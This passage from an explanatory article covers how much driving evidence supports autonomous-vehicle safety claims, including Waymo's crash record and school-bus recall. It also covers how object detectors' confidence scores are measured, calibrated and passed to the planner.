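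The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate above 1% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. People often misread it as the probability that the miss rate is below 1%. A developer who tests 20 versions of a detector, each with a miss rate of 1%, can expect one to pass by luck, and the developer is likely to choose that one.

One miss in 300 images raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the developer then retrains the detector on the image it missed and repeats the test, a run with no misses proves much less than it would have the first time, because the detector has learned from part of the test.

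### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to whole vehicles in a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

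Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes much longer. A fleet with a true death rate 20% lower than theirs would have to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference stood out from chance. About 43 people would die over that distance, compared with 54 if humans had driven it. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before vehicles go on sale.

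Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years. But these are mostly miles of ordinary service on public streets, so they can't help anyone decide whether to allow that service in the first place.

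### Adding what the assessor already believes

Before a vehicle's first public test, its assessor usually has some evidence from simulations and design checks. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with the test miles, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody can justify such a distribution in detail, yet the result depends heavily on it when the test produces no deaths. A prior chosen for convenience can make the result more optimistic than anyone intended.

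Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use it in three steps.

The assessor starts with a claim they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the vehicle meets its safety goal". In the main example, the goal is *g* = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate *h* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The assessor also sets a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ on the death rate, because even perfect software cannot prevent every death from a burst tyre. The 90% confidence might be based on the history of earlier systems that passed similar checks, or on a simple backup that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

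Infinitely many prior distributions fit that claim, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test. If there are no deaths, this worst case puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal *g*, because a clean record would raise confidence more if any of it lay at a lower death rate. The remaining 10% lies just above the human rate *h*, because a vehicle there is more likely than any other too-dangerous vehicle to complete the test without a death.

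Bayes' theorem then gives the mileage. The odds that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver start at 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. After *n* miles without a death, they are

9 × e^((h − g) × n) to 1

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19/9) / (h − g) ≈ 69 million miles

The result changes sharply with the starting claim. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the other two.

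| Confidence in the goal before testing | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

RAND's figure of 275 million miles almost matches the 50% row. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the fleet is safe enough needs only 69 million miles, and the 206 million fewer miles are due entirely to that starting confidence. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would get through 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time, so a clean record of that length only about doubles the odds in the vehicle's favour. RAND's calculation and the Bayesian one also use "95% confidence" differently. In RAND's, it means that a fleet deadlier than human drivers would pass the test at most 5% of the time, while in the Bayesian one it is the assessor's probability that this particular fleet is safe enough.

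The argument then depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence that a new vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The simple backup is of limited help because it still has to detect that something is wrong. If it relies on the same list of objects as the planner, it won't stop for a pedestrian missing from that list.

The method also requires far more miles once somebody has died. Showing a death rate 62% below the human one takes about 186 million miles without a death and 3.88 billion with one. The worst-case prior now moves the 90% to the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible, so a single death is strong evidence that the vehicle's rate is not that low. If the assessor raises the floor to 10⁻¹², the requirement drops to about 2.2 billion miles. Nobody can measure the floor, yet changing it shifts the requirement by more than a billion miles, so the method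 is much easier to use on records without deaths than on records with them.

### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each pedestrian or mile is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Test images often violate this assumption. If the 300 pedestrians come in 30 groups of ten, and each group shares the same lighting, so that the detector always finds either everyone in it or nobody, the developer has 30 trials rather than 300, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

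Zhao and colleagues consider the assumption an acceptable approximation for crashes in many practical situations, as long as the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. But the vehicle's software changes, and rain, roadworks and traffic vary with the season and the city, so a failure rate measured in summer may not hold in winter.

Strictly, an updated vehicle is a new vehicle with no test miles. Whether the old miles count depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues consider a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance that supported the claim of parity with human drivers above, and calculate how many more miles the new version must drive to support the same claim.

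| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more than twice the mileage of the old one, even though it is probably no worse. This is because of the 20% doubt. In the worst case that fits it, the old version is almost perfect and the new one is as deadly as a human driver. The old version's clean record is no evidence against this case, since an almost perfect vehicle would also have a clean record. A very long clean record for the old version even makes the problem worse. An assessor who set the old record aside would need only 69 million miles, but would have to defend the original 90% claim for the new version directly. The same table applies when a company moves unchanged software to a new city.

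One reply is that a verified backup determines most of the vehicle's safety, so changes to the learned components matter little. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because an updated component may create different dangers for the backup to handle.

Since deaths are so rare, companies have sometimes cited a more common event, the disengagement, in which a human test driver takes over. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn against treating fewer disengagements as proof of greater safety. As the software improves, the test driver may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when it matters, which would also lower the number of disengagements.

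### The crash records of driverless fleets

Injury crashes are a better substitute because they are hundreds of times more common than deaths and are harmful in themselves. Most published comparisons concern Waymo, which drove about 271 million miles through June 2026 with no one at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

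For each type of crash, Waymo gives a percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided. From these we can estimate roughly how many crashes happened. The last column shows how far chance alone could move the result, assuming the human figure is exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes (implied) | Human benchmark (implied) | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 185 | 1,026 | 82% | 79–84% |
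| Airbag deployed | 78 | 435 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The human benchmark is not exact, so the real uncertainty is larger, but its error would have to be very large to explain the gap between 185 and 1,026. The serious-injury result is also impressive, but it depends on about three crashes, and three more would reduce it from 95% to about 90%.

Waymo produced these figures itself. In 2025, its researchers also published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, which divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

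Insurance claims offer a partial check, because someone outside the company has to file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers in general, and bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent. The age of the cars explains little of the difference, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with human drivers in recent models with modern assistance features.

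The most independent result comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human miles in the same four places and years. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Austin was the only place where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025, so the city probably contributed few of those miles and its rate may mostly reflect chance. The Austin result is still a reason not to apply the average to each new city.

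The measured safety benefit also depends on which outcome is counted. An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* itself covers every company that must report driverless crashes to NHTSA. Because some of these companies publish no mileage, it can compare only the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at intersections, not crash rates per mile.

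Quartz (2026) reports a different objection from analysts, that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison partly addresses this because it uses human crashes on surface streets in the same areas, but it does not show how the vehicles would perform elsewhere.

### Waymo and the school buses

In American states, drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a driverless Waymo going around such a bus. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the Austin school district then documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. At the time, Waymo was advertising that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes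 than human drivers.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its planning software has a rule that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The rule had caused no known trouble of this kind until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed the module that predicts what other road users will do. The change led some cars that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that they were in its way and illegally drive on while its stop sign was still out.

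The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In October, Waymo noticed its cars passing stopped buses more often and traced the fault. It installed a correction on every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. The recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions, so these cases added nothing to its crash statistics.

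The problem continued after the correction. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23 cases, some from after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta cases happened before the August release, that release cannot fully explain the problem.

One later case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The regulators'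 published documents don't show that Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses more often than people do. Unlike one driver's carelessness, however, a software fault can affect three thousand cars at once.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The later incidents show that the correction left a problem behind, but the weekly rate could still have dropped, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction and much more time has passed since.

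The otherwise good record included specific failures besides those involving school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's May 2026 recall of software that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Another recall that year concerned cars that could enter a closed motorway construction zone and keep driving at speed.

### Which claims the mileage supports

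Waymo's driving record is strong evidence that its vehicles have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets and in the conditions where they have operated. The outside studies also support this, and the difference is large enough that a considerable error in the human benchmark would not erase it.

Claims about deaths are much weaker. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance about a fifth of the time, so such a record would not establish that the fleet was safer. The national rate includes fast rural roads, and the rate on city streets is probably lower, which would raise the mileage needed.

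The 271 million miles also combine years of different software versions, so they are not a record of the software now on the road. The release of 20 August 2025 was replaced eleven weeks later, in early November, which was enough time for about 22 million miles at the fleet's pace that autumn. Human drivers would have about 83 injury crashes over that distance, about five of them serious. A single release can therefore show a large improvement in injury crashes overall. Even with no serious crashes, however, it could demonstrate a reduction in them of just over a third, and it could demonstrate almost nothing about deaths.

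The reliability of a particular behaviour should be measured over encounters rather than miles. To show that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with stopped buses that have their signals on, and no violations. The company says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so it might reach that number within weeks, depending on how many of those buses had stopped with their signals on. Someone would have to check the outcome of each encounter, including those in districts without cameras on their buses, and restart the count after any update that affects how the cars respond to a bus.

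## Measuring and correcting a component's confidence scores

A test record describes a component's performance over hundreds or millions of cases, but a vehicle has to act on one detection at a time, using that detection's confidence score. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian with a score of 0.95. If only 88% of the detections with that score are real pedestrians, any software or person that reads the score as a 95% probability will trust the detector too much.

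### How a network produces a score

For each candidate box and type of object, the last layer of a detector outputs a number called the logit, which can take any positive or negative value. The sigmoid function turns a logit *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to a score of 0.5 and a logit of 3 to 0.95. Networks that must choose exactly one class use a related function, softmax, which makes the scores of all classes add up to 1. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that such a network cannot output "none of the above". Given an image of something new, it still divides all the probability among the classes it was trained on.

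This calculation does not take into account how often similar detections were right. The network learns to produce the logit during training, which usually penalises a correct answer with score *p* by −ln p, or 0.105 for a score of 0.9 and 0.010 for a score of 0.99. Once the network gets nearly every training example right, training can still lower the penalty by pushing the scores towards 1. The network makes more mistakes on new images, but its scores stay high.

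Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared an old 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse, so a developer who picks the most accurate version may get an overconfident one. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues do not claim that size itself is the cause.

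### Expected calibration error

A component's confidence scores are calibrated if, for every value *p*, a share *p* of the outputs with that score is correct. Few outputs have exactly the same score, so developers sort them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the average score in each bin with the share that was right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the weighted average of the differences:

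ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin *m*, N is the total number of outputs, accₘ is the fraction of outputs in the bin that were correct, and confₘ is their average confidence score. A detection usually counts as correct if it names the right class and its box overlaps the annotated box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual minimum is 0.5.

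Suppose a detector produces 2,000 detections:

| Detections | Score | Share right | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 2,000 | | | | 0.06 |

The scores are off by 6 percentage points on average. Here they are all too high, but ECE would be the same if they were all too low by the same amounts, because the formula uses absolute differences.

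A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make confidence scores useful. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes 2,000 detections, of which 1,480 are right. If it gave every detection a score of 0.74, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help distinguish real pedestrians from false alarms.

The result also depends on which detections the developer includes. Detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero, nearly all of them false. Adding 8,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are right, would cut the ECE in the example from 0.06 to 0.012 without improving any of the original scores. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that developers should measure calibration only on detections above the system's operating threshold, since those are the ones it would use in practice.

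### Calibrated on average, wrong about distant pedestrians

Suppose 1,000 pedestrian detections each have a score of 0.80. Of the 800 detections of nearby pedestrians, 88% are correct, and of the 200 detections of distant pedestrians, 48% are correct. That makes 704 + 96 = 800 correct detections, or 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the score is 0.32 too high for distant pedestrians and 0.08 too low for nearby ones. These errors cancel in the average, just as the driver's average trust gap was zero although she misjudged the detector both by day and at night.

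*Beyond Classification* (2023) reports that the detectors RetinaNet and FCOS had similar calibration errors on small objects, but that FCOS was better calibrated on medium-sized objects, even though the two were equally accurate on them.

One remedy, used in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), is to group detections by the position and size of the box as well as by score. This takes a lot of data, because dividing the score, the two position coordinates, the width and the height into five ranges each gives 5⁵ = 3,125 bins, most of which will contain few detections or none. Box size is also only a rough guide to distance, since a nearby child can fill as many pixels as an adult further away.

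### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the scores of a finished network with a single number, the temperature *T*. The developer runs the network on held-out examples with known answers and records the logits. A search then finds the value of T that gives the lowest total penalty on those examples when every logit is divided by T:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The vehicle then uses the corrected score *q* in place of *p*. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. With T = 1.5, the example above becomes:

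| Score before | Score after | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The correction lowers the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to about 0.016 without changing how the detections rank.

On the 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. But temperature scaling doesn't guarantee calibration on new data, and it cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If only 40% of the detections scored 0.55 were right, no temperature could lower their score to 0.40. Platt scaling avoids this limit by adding a shift as well as a scale, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function from old scores to new ones.

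None of these three methods can help with the distant pedestrians in the earlier example. Each method uses only the score, so it gives the same corrected value to every detection that started at 0.80, whatever its distance.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The vehicle's software runs all of them on each image, averages their scores, and measures how much the scores differ.

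Suppose five networks score one detection at 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94. The average is 0.92 and the standard deviation is about 0.01. They score another detection at 0.15, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, which average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The large spread suggests that the second image differs from those in the training data, because networks that tend to agree on familiar examples may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

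An ensemble can produce confidence scores without held-out data, but checking those scores requires it. The main drawback is that five full-sized networks need about five times as much computation as one, both in training and in the car.

Rudner and Toner consider ensembles good enough for some uses, but not where people must be able to rely on the system to identify its likely failures. The networks in an ensemble can all give the same wrong answer, and the small spread between their scores then looks like certainty. The risk is greater when they share training data. Five networks trained on data without snow may all mistake a snow-covered pedestrian for a snowdrift, and if none of them draws a box around the pedestrian, there are no scores to compare.

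### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a range or a set of answers instead of a corrected score, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. To apply it to the left edge of a pedestrian's box, for example, a developer first chooses the share of failures to allow, α, such as 10%. The developer then runs the finished detector on *n* held-out examples and records how many pixels each predicted edge was from the true one. After sorting these errors from smallest to largest, the developer takes the one in position

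k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the margin. On the road, the software reports the predicted edge plus or minus the margin.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 pixels, every prediction gets a margin of 12 pixels. When a new case is just like the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90, and therefore within the margin, at least 90% of the time.

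Conformal prediction assumes that the held-out examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. It assumes nothing about the network, so the guarantee holds even for an inaccurate one, though the margins will be wider. A margin computed from daytime examples guarantees nothing at night, because night images are not exchangeable with daytime ones.

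| Method | Data needed | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Held-out examples with answers | A corrected score | None |
| Ensemble | Training data, used several times | An average score and a spread | None |
| Conformal prediction | Held-out examples with answers | A range or a set of classes | Average coverage, under exchangeability |

Coverage is the share of cases in which the range contains the true answer, and the guarantee applies only to average coverage. Suppose 90% of both the held-out examples and the driving are in daylight, where coverage is 94%, and the other 10% are at night, where coverage is 54%. Average coverage is then 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 90%, as guaranteed, even though nearly half of the ranges at night miss the true answer.

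The developer can get a guarantee for night driving by calculating a separate margin from night examples. The vehicle must then be able to tell which margin applies. For coverage of 1 − α, the developer needs at least 1/α − 1 night examples to get a finite margin, which is nine for 90% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. A developer who also separates rain, snow and unlit roads needs that many for each combination.

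### Missed pedestrians have no score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from the detector's outputs, so pedestrians the detector misses don't affect it. A detector that reports only the ten easiest pedestrians in a crowd of 100, with scores that match its accuracy on those ten, has an ECE of zero.

Many detector failures are missed objects. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) tested a detector on a different driving dataset from the one it was trained on. The detector missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its detections were wrong, according to the summary in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026).

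Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, can put a limit on misses. It adjusts the threshold below which the software discards detections. The developer calculates the average share of objects missed per image at each threshold, and picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(n × average miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

To keep the expected miss rate on a new image at or below 20%, the average miss rate on 100 held-out images must be at most 19.2%. This guarantee holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the held-out ones.

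Lowering the threshold recovers only objects that the detector gave some score. In a preprint reporting work in progress, Taylor and colleagues found that 11–18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001. Adjusting the scores cannot recover these objects, so no threshold can guarantee a miss rate below that level.

### Calibrating the position of the box

A vehicle must also locate the pedestrian, and a high score for the correct class is little evidence that the location is right. If each of a box's four coordinates is allowed to fail 10% of the time, the whole box could fail up to 40% of the time, because the four failures may happen in different cases. The usual correction for 90% coverage of the whole box therefore lets each coordinate fail only 2.5% of the time.

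Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested such margins on three driving datasets. They allowed a 10% error rate per coordinate, which guarantees 60% coverage for the whole box. They compared a fixed margin with one that grows with the network's estimate of each coordinate's uncertainty. Overlap in this table is measured between the true box and the box enlarged by the margin, so a higher figure means less wasted space.

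| Dataset | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | Overlap, fixed | Overlap, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Coverage stayed above the guaranteed 60% everywhere, and scaling made the boxes tighter but lowered coverage by two or three points. However, at an overlap of 43%, an enlarged box that contains the true box has more than twice its area, and about a quarter of the true boxes on BDD still extended outside the enlarged ones.

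The detector had been trained on BDD, but Ries and colleagues appear to have calculated the CODA margins from CODA images. The CODA result therefore suggests that the method works with a detector in unfamiliar conditions if the developer has annotated examples from those conditions. It doesn't show whether margins from BDD would have held on CODA.

Ensembles have done much worse than conformal prediction at producing ranges that contain an object's true bounding box. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, the ranges in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) covered 88% of boxes in everyday photographs, close to the 90% target, while an ensemble's ranges covered 21%. Both figures exclude objects the detector missed.

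Errors in the coordinates can also be correlated. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) gives the example of a lidar detector that located the near end of a vehicle straight ahead well but made large errors about the far end. Its errors in position and length were therefore correlated, which calibrating each separately would not reveal.

### From clear days to fog, rain and night

A large 2019 comparison, cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), found that both accuracy and calibration get worse under distribution shift. Results from recent experiments on driving data are more mixed.

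Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images only and tested them in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. For DETR, ECE rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night, and for Faster R-CNN it rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain. Most of the error was already there in clear weather. The three YOLO detectors, a family built for speed, never exceeded 0.022. These are the results for the most accurate of them, YOLO11m:

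| Condition | ECE, all objects | Share of "person" detections that were right | Share of people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.021 | 75% | 45% |
| Rain | 0.016 | 72% | 58% |
| Night | 0.014 | 74% | 64% |

YOLO11m had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) at night than by day. Mahin and colleagues take the low ECE as a sign of reliable confidence, which is fair for the detections that YOLO11m made. But the low ECE is not evidence of safe night driving, because the model missed nearly two thirds of the people at night.

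Kuzucu and colleagues tested whether a correction learned in clear weather still works in fog. They fitted isotonic regression on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested it on the same kind of images with artificial fog or other damage, such as noise and blur. Their calibration error compares each confidence score with how well the predicted box overlaps a real object. Their detection error combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes. Both run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

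| Test images | Calibration error, uncorrected | Calibration error, corrected | Detection error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20.3 | 9.0 | 56.8 |
| Artificial fog | 18.5 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Other damage | 21.4 | 16.4 | 80.5 |

The correction still worked well in fog, though the detector itself got much worse. On the other damaged images, the correction lost more than half of its benefit. The fog was a mild test because software had added it to pictures from the same cameras and the same set of cities, whereas real fog also changes the traffic and the lighting.

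The night results of Taylor and colleagues are less encouraging. They set a threshold on clear daytime images so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects, but with the same threshold it missed 28–36% at night. Thresholds calculated from night images brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any vehicle to use. The new thresholds restored the guarantee only mathematically, and the vehicle still needed a better night detector.

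A single threshold for mixed weather, tested on real images of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, missed 25.1% of objects in fog. The miss rate in fog exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data. The guarantee failed for fog even though the held-out data included images of fog.

### Held-out data with the same gaps

All of these corrections come from held-out data, which usually have the same gaps as the training data. If a developer's images contain no snow, the developer fits the temperature and calculates the conformal margin without any snowy examples. The scores pass every calibration check the developer can run, but nobody knows how reliable they are on a snowy street. Correcting the scores can make overtrust worse, because the developer can truthfully call them calibrated.

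Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Kuzucu and colleagues measured what can happen when this assumption fails. On everyday photographs, a detector had a calibration error of 12.8 percentage points. Isotonic regression fitted on matching photographs cut the error to 1.3, but fitting it on a different photograph collection raised the error from 12.8 to 14.2.

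Conditions on the road can differ from the held-out data in more than weather. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, add that a customer's sensors may be misaligned or adjusted differently from those on the recording cars. Held-out data from the same recording cars can't show how these differences affect the component.

The guarantee of conformal prediction weakens gradually as driving conditions move away from those in the held-out data. It drops by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sets of conditions. If that distance is 0.3 for a new drive, a 90% guarantee becomes a 60% guarantee. But nobody can calculate the distance without data from similar drives, and a developer with enough of that data could calibrate on it directly. Rudner and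 Toner note that the assumption of unchanged conditions fails in the applications where people most want to know how uncertain a network is.

Shift can also make scores too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to turn a detector's outputs into calibrated probabilities, using 21,831 images from one driving dataset. On other images from that dataset, the second model's ECE was about 0.001. On foggy images from another dataset, however, 17% of the detections with a probability of about 9% were real. Scores that are too low aren't safer than scores that are too high if the software discards low-scoring detections, because it then misses any real pedestrians among them.

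### Adapting during a drive

Since no held-out set can include everything, some researchers try to adjust the scores while the component is in use, for example by choosing a separate correction for each image. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) calls a single temperature for all images unrealistic and trains another network to predict the temperature from the image. This can help with variation that the held-out data include, such as bright and dull days. But the second network is also learned, so if those data include no snowy streets, the temperature it predicts for one is as much of a guess as the detector's score.

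Taylor and colleagues tried something similar with thresholds, predicting the best one for each image from its pixels, the pattern of its scores or the detector's internal values. All three versions failed tests that the team had specified in advance. Between 87% and 91% of the benefit of choosing the perfect threshold for each image was due to chance, which left little for any method to learn. Switching thresholds according to the weather is also difficult, because the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

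A more ambitious approach is to retrain the detector on its own output, treating high-scoring detections from the new conditions as correct annotations. This relies on scores that may be wrong. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, warns that this approach trains the detector on confident false detections and discards correct detections with low scores. If the detector repeatedly labels a reflection on a wet surface as a pedestrian, with a score of 0.95, retraining will push that score higher.

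A third approach adjusts the margin using feedback. Suppose the software widens its margin by 0.9 pixels every time the true position falls outside it, and narrows it by 0.1 pixels every time the position falls inside. The margin settles where failures are one ninth as common as successes, which is a failure rate of 10%. This works in any weather and doesn't require exchangeability. However, the 10% is only a long-run average. If fog suddenly raises the necessary margin from 12 pixels to 30, at least 20 failures must happen before the margin is wide enough.

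A related method gives less weight to held-out examples that seem unlike the present conditions. Taylor and colleagues report that it reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6% on artificial data with sudden changes, against a limit of 20%. The weights are guesses, since nobody knows how different the present conditions are. The test did not involve object detection.

Feedback also requires the right answer soon after the prediction. A motion predictor can get that answer because, a few seconds later, the vehicle can observe where the cyclist went. A detector gets much less feedback. If it first reports a pedestrian at 20 metres, the software can infer that it probably missed the same person at 40 metres and count that as a failure. If the detector never reports the pedestrian, the software counts no failure and keeps shrinking the margin.

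## How misplaced confidence reaches the planner

A wrong confidence score can do harm only when part of the vehicle acts on it. In a modular design, the detector's output goes through a tracker and a motion predictor before reaching the planner. Engineers can pass the detector's uncertainty along at each step, but they often drop it because the next module has no input for it.

### How doubt disappears

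Suppose a woman is pushing a bicycle across the road 40 metres ahead, and the detector gives her box a confidence score of 0.52. The software usually discards boxes that score below a threshold, say 0.5, and puts the rest on the object list. If the list contains no scores, the planner treats her as certainly there. With a score of 0.48 she would not be on the list, and the planner would treat that stretch of road as empty.

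Uncertainty about the type of object is lost in the same way. If the detector assigns a probability of 55% to "cyclist" and 45% to "pedestrian", a typical list includes only "cyclist". The predictor then forecasts a ride along the lane and leaves out the 45% chance that the person is on foot and about to cross.

Between the detector and the predictor, the tracker links detections from successive images into one moving object and estimates its speed. Many trackers accept an object only after several detections and delete it after several misses, which works well against random errors. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of images, and the misses are independent, it misses her in five consecutive images only 0.03% of the time. But if it misses her because of her dark coat, it may miss her in every image, and a tracker designed for random errors will delete her even though she is still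 there.

Perception errors sometimes last many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that failed to report a car in the vehicle's own lane for about 16 seconds and another that tracked a nonexistent object for 19 seconds.

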